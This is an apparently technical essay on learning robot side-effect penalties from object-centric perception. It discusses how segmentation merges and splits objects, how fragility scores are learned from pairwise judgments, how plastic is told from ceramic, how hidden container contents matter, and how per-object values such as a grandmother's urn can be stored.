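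Learning an object's category by interacting with it may be reasonable for zombies, but it is a bad method for vases, because the interaction that would best show whether an unfamiliar object is fragile is the one that breaks it. A robot could tap the object gently or lift it to feel its weight, though the experiments don't cover this.

Stanić and colleagues came closer to testing new instances. They made four differently colored versions of Crafter's most common objects, including trees, cows, zombies and skeletons. In the hardest condition, agents trained with only the first version and then played with only the other three. Ordinary agents failed to generalize to the changed games. The researchers' object-centric agents did better, but they learned what to attend to from rewards instead of discovering objects first.

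The results are encouraging for extending a penalty learned on three blue vases to a green one, but the changes affected only color. The score also measured what the agents achieved, such as defeating a zombie, rather than how much damage they avoided.

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well agents that received slots from several discovery methods handled objects in new colors. In one task, the agent had to reach a blue square, and the attempt ended without reward if it touched anything else first. New colors on the other objects hardly affected success. In another task, the agent had to find the one object that had no duplicate in the scene, and new colors greatly reduced success for every method that had done better than chance. Even an agent that received each object's true type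 as a number fell from almost 100 percent success to 30 percent or less, because the new types had numbers it had never encountered. The agents with slots usually did better than this one on the new colors.

An agent can avoid everything that isn't a blue square without knowing what the other objects are, much as a robot with a whitelist can leave a goblet alone without having a category for it. But a robot that has to decide whether to take a ten-step detour around an object or no detour at all needs to compare it with objects it knows. This is closer to the task in which new colors hurt performance most.

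Yoon and colleagues found that changing the number of objects caused less trouble. The agents with slots generally maintained their success, even in the tasks that required comparisons. This agrees with the results from Hunter.

### Predicting reward from a history of slots

Locatello and colleagues suggested predicting rewards as a future use for slots. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated robot arm. It uses a video version of Slot Attention that starts each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, so each slot tends to stay with the same object. A second network predicts how the slots will change after an action. The system can then train on predicted sequences of slots instead of moving the arm every time.

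The reward model takes all the slots from the current frame and every earlier one as input. It is a transformer, a network that determines how much each piece of information should influence the others. At each time step, an extra vector collects whatever information is relevant from the slots so far, with a built-in preference for recent frames. The model then assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible rewards, and the prediction is their average:

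*r̂* = Σₖ *p*ₖ *b*ₖ,

where *b*ₖ is a possible reward and *p*ₖ is its probability. If the model gives 0 a probability of 0.7 and −10 a probability of 0.3, it predicts −3. The possible rewards include negative numbers, so the same model could learn a penalty if someone supplied examples.

A history helps with this. To tell that the robot broke a vase rather than found some shards, the model needs a record of the whole vase from earlier. A history also lets the model keep track of something that has gone out of sight. In one of the researchers' examples, the robot's policy, which has the same design as the reward model, used the position of a goal marker that had been hidden for 15 steps.

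But the model predicts one number for the whole scene. Unlike the weighted sum, it has no separate term for each object, so it isn't guaranteed to double the penalty when two vases break instead of one. However, its prediction can depend on relations between objects, such as whether one plate is on top of another.

How a network combines the slots can matter as much as the slots themselves. Yoon and colleagues compared a transformer with a simpler network that takes the same slots as one long list. In the task of finding the object without a duplicate, the transformer succeeded 98 percent of the time and the simpler network 24 percent.

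### What Mosbach and colleagues varied

In four of the eight main tasks, the arm had to find and then reach, push or pick up a target that was always either red or the reddest object. The number and colors of the other objects changed from one attempt to the next. In the other four tasks, the target was the object whose color differed from the rest, so the robot had to compare the objects.

Mosbach and colleagues report an average success rate of 89 percent on the tasks with a red target, compared with 82 and 84 percent for two leading methods that do not divide the scene into objects. On the tasks that required comparisons, their system averaged 75 percent, and the other two averaged 33 and 17 percent. A version of their system without slots averaged 7 percent, although it had about five times as many parameters. Slots therefore seem to help a great deal when the reward depends on how objects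 compare.

The objects in these tasks were spheres and blocks in both training and testing. The system always succeeded on other tasks with a hammer and a button, but it learned each of those tasks directly. The tests therefore show that a reward can depend on the right object when colors and numbers vary within a familiar range, but not that the reward model would recognize an object of a new shape.

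Slots can fail on events that were rare in their training data, which is a risk for a penalty learned this way. The researchers first trained the slots on recordings of random movements, in which the arm almost never lifted a block. They then kept the slots fixed, and when the arm later lifted a block, the block dissolved in the reconstruction. In another example, a lifted blue block merged with the blue parts of the arm. Continuing to train the slots on the robot's new experience fixed both problems.

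A robot that learns its object slots from everyday experience will have seen few broken vases, so it could fail to represent the shards when it needs to predict the penalty for breaking a vase. Continued training would help only after the robot had broken something, unless someone provided videos of accidents.

A task reward also teaches the robot to ignore objects that the penalty should cover. Mosbach and colleagues examined which slots influenced the robot's choices and found that it concentrated on the arm, the block and the goal, and ignored the other objects. That is efficient for moving a block, but the robot would probably ignore a vase on the shelf too. The penalty therefore needs its own examples, even if it uses the same slots.

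### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a side-effect penalty on slots and then tested it on objects absent from the training data. Researchers are still developing object-centric methods for predicting the effects of actions, as *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) illustrates, but they continue to focus on tasks rather than side effects.

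*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) teaches an agent skills that each change a chosen part of its surroundings, and penalizes changes to the rest. In one of its test environments, agents could not complete the task without the penalty, and did slightly worse when the penalty was too large. The method works with a list of separate state variables instead of slots from images, so it doesn't have to find the objects.

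*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) does start from images. Its model learns a compressed description of the scene and uses it to predict the next image, the reward and a safety cost of 0 or 1. A second network estimates how much cost will follow from each action, and the agent learns to keep that estimate within a limit. But the compressed description isn't divided into objects, so the penalty could depend on the background, as described at the beginning.

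The missing experiment could combine existing parts. A researcher could replace the compressed description with slots, train the cost function on accidents with some vases, and measure the cost it predicts for breaking vases of different shapes and colors. Including plastic vases in the test would show whether the model had learned to protect fragile objects or just anything tall with a narrow neck.

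## How wrongly divided scenes distort the penalty

Mistakes in slots or boxes carry over to a cost function that uses them. The examples so far have given each plate a weight of 8 and assumed that the robot counts the plates correctly. If it counts one plate or four where there are two, the predicted cost of an accident changes even though every weight is right.

### One plate, two plates or four

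Suppose the robot knocks the stack off the table and both plates break. The true cost is 8 + 8 = 16. If the vision system merges the stack into one object and classifies it as a plate, the sum has one term and the predicted cost is 8. If it splits each plate into two pieces and classifies every piece as a plate, the sum has four terms and the predicted cost is 32. If each step costs 1, the robot should take up to 16 extra steps to avoid breaking the plates. The merge would make it careless, because it would take at most 8, and the split would make it needlessly cautious, because it would take up to 32.

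Merging can also make the robot too cautious. Lifting the upper plate off a merged stack looks like pulling one object apart, so the cost function may penalize a harmless action. But the relational rule about pulling out the lower plate never applies to a merged stack, because it requires one object to be on another, so the robot can pull without penalty. If the vision system splits a single plate into a rim and a center, it may register the center as lying on the rim. The rule then penalizes the robot for pulling a plate that isn't in a stack.

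A split does no harm if the vision system made the same split when the robot learned the weight. Suppose the system divided all three blue vases into a neck and a body. The owner penalized each accident by 10, so the robot learned a weight of 5 for each piece, and another vase that splits the same way gets the correct total of 10. But if the system treats a squat vase with no distinct neck as one object, that vase gets only 5. New objects are at particular risk because the system may divide an unfamiliar shape differently from the shapes in the training data.

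### Objects that disappear

A missed object adds 0 to the predicted cost, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to be careful around it. Sometimes the miss can be detected in the reconstructed image. If no slot accounts for a small dark vase, the image is wrong at that spot, and the robot could use the error as a reason to look again.

An object absorbed into the background may leave no such trace. The wall shows through the crystal goblet on the sideboard, so a background segment can reproduce the goblet's pixels fairly well. The predicted cost is again 0, but now the reconstruction looks complete.

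Grouping by color or texture can cause both merging and splitting. A green vase and the green plastic watering can beside it may share a slot, while a vase with broad blue and white bands may be split between two. Suppose the vase has a weight of 10 and the can a weight of 0. If the robot classifies the shared slot as a vase, it takes detours to avoid a watering can. If it classifies the slot as a can, it will break the vase to save a single step. In the earlier example of the green bottles, the robot separated the new vase correctly but miscategorized it because of its color. Here color causes an error earlier, when the robot divides the scene into objects.

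### How often this happens

These errors are common on real video. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, tested two slot methods on YouTube-VIS, a collection of ordinary videos with a correct mask for each object. They compared masks by intersection over union, the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. At a threshold of 0.5, SlotContrast, an earlier leading method, had a matching slot for only 24.9 percent of the objects, and their own method had one for 30.3 percent. Even at a threshold of 0.3, about half the objects had no match.

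Splitting was less severe. Among the objects that at least one slot represented, SlotContrast used an average of 1.38 slots per object and the new method used 1.26. If each slot carried a full penalty, the total for these objects would be 38 percent too high with SlotContrast and 26 percent too high with the new method. In one video, SlotContrast divided a person into torso, head and arm.

Moon and colleagues also report 1.21 and 1.18 objects per matched slot to measure merging. But no slot can overlap two separate objects by more than 0.5 in the same frame, so these figures probably come from slots that switched from one object to another during a video. Many true merges will instead count as misses.

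A miss rate is hard to translate into a penalty, as the stacked plates show. If the two plates look equally large and one slot covers both, the slot's overlap with each plate is exactly 0.5. If each plate is instead split into equal halves, the overlap of each half with its plate is also 0.5. A benchmark that requires an overlap above 0.5 counts two missed plates in both cases, although the predicted cost is half the true cost when the plates are merged and double when they are split.

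In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, Weis, Chitta and colleagues (2020) used such a benchmark on computer-generated videos. When the objects were plain colored shapes, the learned methods missed between 2 and 21 percent of them. One of the methods that missed the most often covered two overlapping objects with a single mask. The researchers then filled the shapes and the background with pieces of photographs, keeping similar shapes and motion. The methods that could run on these videos missed 65 to 88 percent of the objects and produced roughly as many false objects as there were real ones. They mostly split the scene where the color changed, although people can easily pick out the shapes by their motion.

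Color also explains some of the success on the plain shapes. Clustering pixels by color, with no learned notion of an object, missed only 1 percent of the shapes, though it produced about one false object for every real one. All the learned methods did worse when the objects in a video had the same color.

Dittadi and colleagues found that altered objects usually kept their own slots, and they also tested changes to whole scenes. Covering part of the image with a gray square had little effect on how well the methods separated objects, but cropping the image to its center and enlarging it often made them do much worse. The view changes similarly when a robot moves closer to a shelf, so the robot may divide the same vases differently up close than from across the room. The scenes were all synthetic, and a robot trained on images from many distances might do better.

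### What the training objective rewards

When reconstruction is the training signal, a grouping is good if it helps describe appearance accurately with a limited number of vectors. This standard doesn't take into account what people would mind losing.

Suppose the goblet covers 100 pixels and differs from the wall behind it by 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to the total squared error. Leaving out a poster that covers 2,000 pixels and differs from the wall by 0.3 adds 2,000 × 0.3² = 180. If the network can represent only one of them, representing the poster reduces the error 720 times as much. According to Weis and colleagues, the methods fail on objects that resemble the background because missing such an object adds little to the error, so the methods never learn to reconstruct it properly.

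The same objective encourages splitting, because more slots generally allow a better reconstruction. Moon and colleagues point out that several slots may share one object as long as the error falls. To counter this, they start training with two slots, which forces each to cover a broad region, and add more in stages, going to three and then seven on the real videos. Each new slot starts as a slightly altered copy of a slot with a large reconstruction error. The staged schedule raised a standard score for grouping pixels from 36.1 to 42.6, and two further changes raised it to 44.8. The full method brought only a small gain on MOVi-E, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to 23 objects. The researchers attribute this to merging, which they say is the main problem there.

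The remedy would probably not help the goblet, because new slots go where the reconstruction is poor, and the background already reconstructs the goblet fairly well.

Reconstruction error is still a useful guide in simple scenes. In Dittadi and colleagues' tests, models with lower reconstruction error tended to separate objects better. But they cite other work in which objects had complex textures, as many household objects do. In that work, reconstruction error no longer predicted how useful the slots were, though how well the model separated the objects still did.

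### Have segmentation models solved the division?

A designer can avoid reconstruction by using a pretrained segmentation model. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that such models have largely solved object separation. They tested Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) and HQES without further training. HQES was originally trained on only 151,000 images. On MOVi-E, the average best overlap between the masks and the true objects was 29.9 percent for the best slot method in their comparison, 63.8 percent for HQES and 69.7 percent for SAM.

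The advantage was smaller on the foreground adjusted Rand index, the pixel-grouping score that Moon and colleagues raised to 44.8 on real video. HQES scored 87.2 on MOVi-E and the slot method 71.1. Moon and colleagues have since reached 84.9 on single frames, about the same as SAM, though their method was trained on MOVi-E. This score counts only pixels that belong to real objects. If a method merges a goblet, and no other object, with the background, the goblet's pixels stay in one group and the score doesn't fall. The average overlap does fall, because a mask covering the goblet and the whole wall matches the goblet poorly. The overlap is therefore more informative for a cost function, and it is also the measure on which the segmentation models have their largest lead.

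Real tables are harder to segment than the MOVi scenes. Fang, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2024), in *Embodied Uncertainty-Aware Object Segmentation*, ran SAM on 2,390 images of tabletops with an average of 7.5 objects each. SAM's automatic masks had a recall of 91.2 percent but a precision of 29.0 percent. That suggests roughly three masks per object, although some probably covered the table or the background. With one penalty per mask, the robot would be far too cautious. Combining SAM with a detector set to find "a rigid object" raised precision to 92.7 percent but lowered recall to 73.2 percent, so the robot would more often be careless.

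SAM is particularly weak on glass, which is a problem for the goblet. In *MultiClear* (2025), a study of a robotic glove for grasping transparent objects, SAM had trouble outlining an upside-down glass and a wine glass. Another segmentation network outlined all six objects tested without special training on glass, so not all such models share the weakness. SAM 2, a later version, can search an image from a grid of starting points. In *Semantic Segmentation of Transparent and Opaque Drinking Glasses* (2025), it divided objects into too many regions when the grid had too many points and missed some of the smaller glasses when it had too few.

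*DIGS* (2026), which builds three-dimensional maps from segmented images, reports that the masks of a transparent cup and a transparent box spread into the background. If a goblet's mask spread this way in a safety filter like that of Brunke and colleagues, the goblet's forbidden region would grow and the robot would avoid empty space.

Even with perfect outlines, a system must still identify which objects matter. When Rubinstein and colleagues ran their cut-out test on ImageNet-9, another set of pictures with misleading backgrounds, choosing the cut-out with the true label raised accuracy from 91.9 to 95.2 percent, but choosing it automatically lowered accuracy to 88.6 percent.

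It can also be unclear where a category begins and ends. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, built a model to find every instance of a short phrase such as "striped cat". On their main benchmark it scored 54.1, compared with 72.8 for people. They also note that many phrases have no single correct answer, since "mirror" may or may not include the frame, and they accept any of three experts' readings. A cost function has to settle such cases, because its penalty depends on whether a robot that cracks the frame has damaged the mirror. Better outlines will not determine the right penalty, because it depends on the owner.

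### Letting the penalty shape the division

If reconstruction rewards the wrong groupings, a designer could add the penalty to the training objective:

*L* = *L*_reconstruction + *λ*(*Ĉ* − *C*)²,

where *C* is the cost the owner reports for an accident, *Ĉ* is the predicted cost, and *λ* sets how much errors in the cost count. A network that merges the plates and predicts 8 instead of 16 then has a reason to change its grouping as well as its weights.

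The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Dittadi and colleagues retrained only the network that reads properties from slots, and it recovered little of the performance it had lost on altered images, which suggests that the grouping network has to change too. Agnew and Domingos's agent merged pieces partly according to the rewards they predicted. It lost 8.5 points on average in the game with the changing balls, compared with 25.3 without the merging step. But in Yi and colleagues' Crafter experiment, the agent that learned about objects from rewards alone did much worse than the one that discovered them first. The penalty is therefore more promising as an addition to reconstruction than as a replacement for it. No published study seems to have tried the combination on side effects.

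A penalty also gives limited information about where objects begin and end. If the only complaint is a penalty of 16 for a broken stack, one object with a penalty of 16 fits it as well as two plates with a penalty of 8 each. The robot can tell these apart only after an accident in which a single plate breaks. The complaints give no information about the goblet, because it has never been in an accident.

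### Carrying doubt about the division into the cost

Instead of committing to one division, the robot can keep several and average the cost over them:

*Ĉ* = Σ_D *P*(*D*) *C*_D,

where *D* is a possible division of the scene, *P*(*D*) its probability, and *C*_D the cost the robot would predict if *D* were correct. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the stack being one plate and 0.4 to its being two. The predicted cost of knocking it over is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 16 = 11.2, instead of the 8 it would get from its best guess. The difference is more important for pulling out the lower plate. If that has a penalty of 8, the best guess gives 0, because it includes no second plate. The average gives 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, which is enough to justify a three-step detour.

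Fang and colleagues get such probabilities by querying SAM at several random points in a region. Their system treats the region as settled if the masks agree. Where they disagree, as they often do for stacks, it assembles several complete divisions and gives each a probability equal to the share of attempts that produced it. The most probable division scored 85.3 out of 100 on the tabletop images, compared with 84.1 for the best earlier method. Using the right answer to pick the best division on each list would have scored 88.4. The list sometimes contains a better division than the one ranked first, and an averaged cost can give that division some weight.

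The robot can also reduce its uncertainty by touching things. In 20 real scenes, Fang and colleagues' robot simulated possible pokes and chose the one whose outcome would best distinguish the remaining ways to divide the scene. Three pokes chosen this way raised the score from 78.2 to 86.5, while random pokes raised it from 78.5 to 82.0. A light push is a reasonable way to test whether a stack is one object or two, but it is risky when the object is a vase on a windowsill.

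Research on reward machines gives some evidence about computing rewards from uncertain perception. A reward machine computes rewards from a sequence of events, such as picking up coffee and then delivering it, and depends on another component to report which events occurred. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested agents that dug for gold with imperfect information about where it was. One approach treated each report as true or false according to a threshold, and another updated probabilities as if the reports were independent. Both were nearly optimal with perfect reports, but each was sensitive to errors in at least one test, and the independent updates did poorly overall. A robot that looks at the stack 20 times from the same place could make a similar mistake by counting each look as independent evidence.

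*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) instead calculates guiding rewards by weighting each possible state of the machine by its probability, much like the averaged cost above. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a method that also uses probabilities over the machine's states performed about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines. Both studies dealt with errors about whether events had happened, not how many objects there were, so they support the general approach more than its use on stacked plates.

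Averaging cannot restore an object that appears in none of the divisions. If SAM never separates the goblet from the wall, the goblet adds nothing to any *C*_D, so the averaged penalty protects it no better than the penalty from the best guess alone.

### Asking about an object that fits no category

The robot can ask a person about doubts that another look would not resolve. An answer is useful only if it could change what the robot does. Suppose avoiding an object takes three extra steps, and the robot thinks the object is equally likely to be a ceramic vase worth 10 or a plastic one worth 0. Without an answer, it takes the detour, because the expected damage of 5 is greater than 3. With an answer, it takes the detour only half the time, for an average of 1.5 extra steps. The robot should therefore ask if the question would bother the owner less than the 1.5 steps it saves. If the object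 is either a vase worth 10 or a plate worth 8, the robot takes the detour either way and has no reason to ask.

This calculation works only if the true category is among the options. Category probabilities usually have to add up to 1, so a goblet that resembles nothing in the training data may still get a 0.9 probability of being a vase. The robot should therefore also ask about any object beyond the maximum distance suggested earlier for clusters, even if one category is far more probable than the others.

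Carion and colleagues provide evidence that a few answers from a person can substantially improve how a scene is divided. They simulated a person who corrected SAM 3 by drawing boxes around objects it had missed or wrongly included. Three boxes raised the score by 21.6 points over the text phrase alone. This was 2.0 points better than perfectly correcting the same number of individual masks, because SAM 3 also applies each box to similar objects. One answer about a goblet could likewise cover the other goblets in the cupboard. The gains leveled off after four boxes because boxes do not repair poor outlines. The simulation also assumed that the person never made a mistake.

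That person could also see the whole image and knew what SAM 3 had missed. A robot that asks only about the objects it has found will never ask about a goblet it has mistaken for part of the wall. It could instead show its owner a picture of the room with the objects it has found outlined, and ask her to point out any it has missed.

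## When objects of one kind differ in what harm to them costs

A robot that finds, outlines and names every object in the room correctly can still set the wrong penalties. The plastic vase still has the ceramic vase's weight of 10, the goblet still has no learned weight, and the urn has the same weight as any other urn. Of the three parts of the error described earlier, misassignment is now zero, and most of the remaining error is within-category spread.

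The robot lacks a different kind of fact in each case. The two vases differ in material, which the robot can sometimes see. Whether an opaque mug holds tea is a hidden state, but the robot might discover it by lifting the mug. The urn's connection to a grandmother is a fact about its past, and the robot can learn it only from someone who knows.

### Attaching the penalty to a property

If the robot could predict exactly what a fall does to each object, the harm term for the plastic vase in the weighted sum would be 0 and the shared weight wouldn't matter. But to predict the bounce, the robot has to know that the vase is plastic. It needs an estimate for this particular object, which its name does not supply. The cost could then take the form

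*C* = Σₒ *v*(*o*) *d*(*f*(*o*), *a*),

where *f*(*o*) is the object's estimated fragility, *d* is the share of its value that action *a* would probably destroy, and *v*(*o*) is what its loss would cost the owner. Suppose *v* is 10 unless the robot has learned otherwise. A push that would probably shatter the goblet then has a penalty near 10, although nobody has complained about goblets, and the same push has a penalty near 0 for the plastic vase. Fragility can't replace *v*, because an egg breaks more easily than a vase and hardly anyone minds.

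*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) computes something close to *d* for individual objects. Its library describes 91 objects by shape, material and published strength measurements. After a simulated robot grips an object, a physics solver calculates how much force at the contact points would have deformed or fractured it. For eggs, the model's predictions were within 8 to 21 percent of the breaking loads measured in separate tests.

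The publicly available robot policies tested hardly adjusted their grip to the object, and mostly commanded the gripper to open or close almost fully. Retraining one policy on grip settings suited to each object made it complete more tasks without damage but fewer tasks overall, and the gentler handling generalized only to a limited extent. The library includes only objects whose appearance gives some clue to how to grip them, so it would exclude a plastic vase that looks ceramic.

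### How PhysObjects measures fragility

The most direct evidence on judging fragility from photographs comes from PhysObjects, the dataset in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023). Its images of real homes cover 4,203 individual objects in 277 categories. Crowd workers provided 39,600 annotations of properties such as mass, material, contents and fragility, and the researchers generated another 417,000 from category names.

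The researchers split the objects within each category, putting about 73 percent of all objects in the training set, 15 percent in the validation set and 12 percent in the test set. Most test objects are therefore new instances of familiar kinds, like the vase on the windowsill.

The workers compared two objects at a time and chose the one they would handle more carefully to avoid breaking it, because it is hard to rate an object's fragility on a scale of 1 to 10. They could also answer that the two were equal or that they couldn't tell from the pictures. Three workers judged each pair. In one pair out of five, both objects came from the same category, because Gao and colleagues wanted the model to learn differences within categories too.

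They then trained InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, on these choices. For each object, they ask the model "Is this object fragile?" and divide the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no":

*s*(*o*) = *p*(yes | *o*) / *p*(no | *o*).

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, gives the probability that a person would call the first object more fragile:

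*P*(*o*₁ > *o*₂) = *s*(*o*₁) / (*s*(*o*₁) + *s*(*o*₂)).

Suppose the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.8 and 0.2 for the ceramic vase, 0.9 and 0.1 for the goblet, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the plastic vase. The scores are then 4, 9 and 0.25. The predicted probability that a person picks the goblet over the ceramic vase is 9/13, or about 0.69, and that they pick the ceramic vase over the plastic one is 4/4.25, or about 0.94. Training adjusts the model to make the workers' actual choices more probable, with an answer of "equal" counting as half a choice for each object.

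### What the fragility scores show

Always giving the most common answer was right on 64.9 percent of the test pairs, and a language model that received only the category names scored the same. InstructBLIP scored 78.4 percent before training on PhysObjects and 94.6 percent afterward. When the researchers changed the question to "Is this object easily breakable?", its score fell to 83.8 percent with that training and 70.3 percent without it.

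The test was small, with 57 pairs before the researchers removed those without a clear majority for one object. The published percentages fit about 37 remaining pairs. If 37 remained, the trained model got 35 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 82 to 99 percent. With the rewording, it got four more pairs wrong. I find that drop more worrying than the small sample, because a penalty shouldn't depend on which synonym a programmer picked.

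The first baseline is also less informative than it looks. The most common answer is either "left" or "right", and the side the more fragile object appears on is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues consider random guessing, at 50 percent, the more natural comparison. With so few pairs, the 64.9 percent from names alone isn't clearly better than guessing.

The researchers chose these pairs because they are hard to settle by name, so the result doesn't show that names are useless in a home. They had first labeled the easy pairs automatically, counting any water glass, for example, as more fragile than any key. On these easy pairs, the untrained model scored 95.0 percent and the trained one 100 percent. Nobody counted how many of a household robot's comparisons are easy, so we don't know how often a category name would be enough.

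For the plastic vase, the most useful pairs are those within a single category. If they made up a fifth of the scored pairs, there were only about seven, and the paper doesn't report them separately. The labels also record people's judgments of photographs. If the workers mistook a plastic vase for ceramic, it would be labeled fragile, and a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

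Training on some properties helped the model less with properties it had not trained on. On comparisons of density, one of the untrained properties, it scored 70.3 percent, up from 54.2 percent. A designer who wants to penalize harm according to a new property would probably need new labels for that property.

### From a fragility score to a penalty

Comparisons determine only the ratios between scores. If every score were ten times as large, all the predicted choices would stay the same, so a score of 4 doesn't imply any particular penalty. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not correspond to physical quantities.

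A few known penalties can supply the missing scale. Suppose the owner has set a penalty of 10 for breaking the ceramic vase and has shown that she doesn't mind if the plastic one falls, which gives it a penalty of 0. If penalties are plotted against the logarithm of the score, a straight line through these two points gives the goblet a penalty of about 13. That is reasonable, but it relies on the assumption of a straight line, which can't be tested with only two points.

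A Bradley–Terry score also measures how consistently people choose, not how much more easily something breaks. If nearly everyone agrees that a wine glass is slightly more fragile than a tumbler, their scores will be far apart even though the difference in fragility is small. Damage measurements like those of Park and colleagues could correct this for some objects, but the values would still have to come from the owner's complaints.

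### Telling plastic from ceramic

People rely heavily on material when they judge fragility. In *I don't want to break it* (2026), a study of devices that change shape, all 18 participants mentioned specific materials. They almost always described glass as fragile and generally described hard plastic as solid. A model that misidentifies an object's material will therefore often estimate its fragility incorrectly.

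No 2025 or 2026 model seems to have a published score on the PhysObjects fragility comparisons. The closest recent evidence is about identifying materials. In *VLMaterial*, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL on photographs of 41 everyday objects. All three models named every object's category correctly, but they named the right material for only 76, 73 and 68 percent of the objects, respectively.

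One transparent plastic cup was classified as glass in all 100 trials, so repeating the question and taking the majority answer would not have exposed the error. That mistake would make a robot take needless detours around the cup. Some frosted glass and ceramic objects were also misclassified as plastic, which would leave breakable objects unprotected. Photographs with about 25 times the resolution did not fix the errors on look-alikes such as a plastic plate that resembled ceramic.

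The problem persists in newer models, though they may do better. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B judged samples of different materials to be the same material more often than people did. Among pairs it had rated as different in both glossiness and metallic appearance, it still judged 39.5 percent to be the same material. In *PAC Bench*, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) asked models about 12 properties, including hardness, weight and contents but not fragility, and also found significant gaps.

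Adding a second sensor to the camera can help identify materials. Zhu and Chen added a radar that estimates how a material responds to an electric field, which doesn't depend on its color or finish. Across three rooms, the camera alone identified 79 percent of materials, the radar alone 42 percent and the two together 96 percent. The combination also identified four imitations that the camera alone had misidentified every time, including a plastic plate with a ceramic finish. However, most measurements were taken from 25 centimeters away, with a fairly smooth side of the object facing the radar, and the system had to measure objects one at a time. A robot planning a route across a room would therefore often have to rely on the camera alone.

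### When a property estimate is worth using

This calculation is my own. Suppose three quarters of the vases in a house are ceramic and the rest are plastic. The cost of knocking over a ceramic vase averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the cost for a plastic vase is zero. The best single weight for all vases is 7.5, and its typical error on one vase is 4.7. If the robot always knew the material, the typical error would be 1.7.

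Now suppose the robot's reading of the material is right 75 percent of the time for both kinds. If it treats every reading as correct and sets the penalty to 10 or 0, the typical error rises to 5.3, so it would do better to ignore the material. Trusting the readings this way beats the single weight only if they are right more than about 81 percent of the time. At 96 percent, the typical error is 2.6. Zhu and Chen's figures cover seven materials instead of two, so they are only a rough guide to whether a robot's readings would be accurate enough.

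A robot that allows for its own error rate avoids the worst of this. If its readings are right 75 percent of the time, a vase that looks ceramic has a 90 percent chance of being ceramic, and one that looks plastic has a 50 percent chance of being ceramic. The penalties become 9 and 5, and the typical error is 4.2, slightly less than with one weight for all vases. But the robot would still take a four-step detour around the plastic vase.

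The benefit is much larger for the goblet. Without a learned weight, its predicted cost is 0, and almost any evidence that it is glass would improve on that prediction.

A penalty that applies across kinds of object also spreads errors across them. A wrong weight for vases affects only vases, but if the robot mistakes frosted glass for plastic, frosted tumblers, lampshades and bowls all lose most of their protection. The owner might not discover this until several had broken.

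I would therefore use the property estimate freely for objects without a learned weight. For objects that have one, I would let the estimate lower the weight only as far as its measured error rate justifies. This would protect the goblet immediately, but the robot would be somewhat too careful with the plastic vase until it had better evidence, such as a radar reading.

### What is inside the cup

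The rule against carrying liquid above a laptop applies only when the cup contains liquid. If the cup is transparent, this is another visible property. But an image of an opaque mug from the side doesn't show whether there is liquid inside, and more training on images can't recover that information.

Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *TouchBench*, tested these two situations separately. They recorded five people handling everyday objects, with a camera on the head and a pressure-sensing glove on the right hand. Each question compared two recordings, such as which of two bottles held more liquid. Four models, including recent versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, averaged 66.4 percent correct when the property was visible to the camera and 49.8 percent when it wasn't. Guessing would give 50 percent. On tasks that had both a visible and a hidden version, the averages were 66.4 and 45.9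 percent, so the difference did not come from harder questions.

The test made the models choose one of the recordings, and their choices often depended on the order of the recordings. Three of the four models picked the second recording in 71 to 82 percent of the hidden cases. A cost function should allow the value "unknown", because the rule about liquids no longer applies once a container is confidently labeled "empty". If an opaque mug has a 40 percent chance of being full, and carrying a full mug over the laptop has a penalty of 10, the robot should use a penalty of 4.

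Touch data supplied part of the missing information. When the researchers added a written summary of the glove's readings, average accuracy on hidden properties rose to 62.9 percent. With the summary and no video, it was 68.7 percent, so the video seems to have interfered. Training one model on video alone also raised its accuracy on these questions, to 67.4 percent. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it learned to use indirect visual clues, such as the thickness of a bundle of stretched rubber bands. Such clues could fail on new objects, just as the color blue fails as a sign that a vase is breakable.

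In *ViTacPhys*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on touch and sight data from one person's grasps of everyday objects, then tested it on new objects of the same categories. It sorted 87.5 percent correctly into light, medium or heavy, compared with 97.2 percent for familiar objects. Its average error in estimating stiffness rose from 5.5 percent on familiar objects to 9.1 percent on new ones. These losses in accuracy are modest, which is encouraging for estimates that have to carry over to new objects.

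A robot can't tell how fragile a vase is from its stiffness, since steel and ceramic vases are both stiff. Weight could help more, because a ceramic vase usually weighs more than a plastic one of the same size. But the robot has to pick the vase up to weigh it, which risks damaging it.

A container's contents can also change which movements are harmful. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A robot that misclassifies its cup as empty may use the faster stop.

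### The grandmother's urn

Neither touch nor radar would reveal why the urn matters. Its fragility might be the same as that of any other urn, and its material is ordinary. The owner has to tell the robot, and the robot has to store what she says with that one object. If *i* is an individual object and *k* its category, the cost could be

*C* = Σᵢ (*w*ₖ + *b*ᵢ) *h*(*i*),

where *b*ᵢ is an extra amount for that object and is 0 unless someone has supplied one. If urns have a weight of 5 and the owner says that losing this one would be as bad as losing six ceramic vases, its extra amount is 55 and its total is 60. The extra amount should not carry over to other urns. If the robot instead treated the owner's remark as feedback about urns in general, it would become absurdly careful in any shop that sells them.

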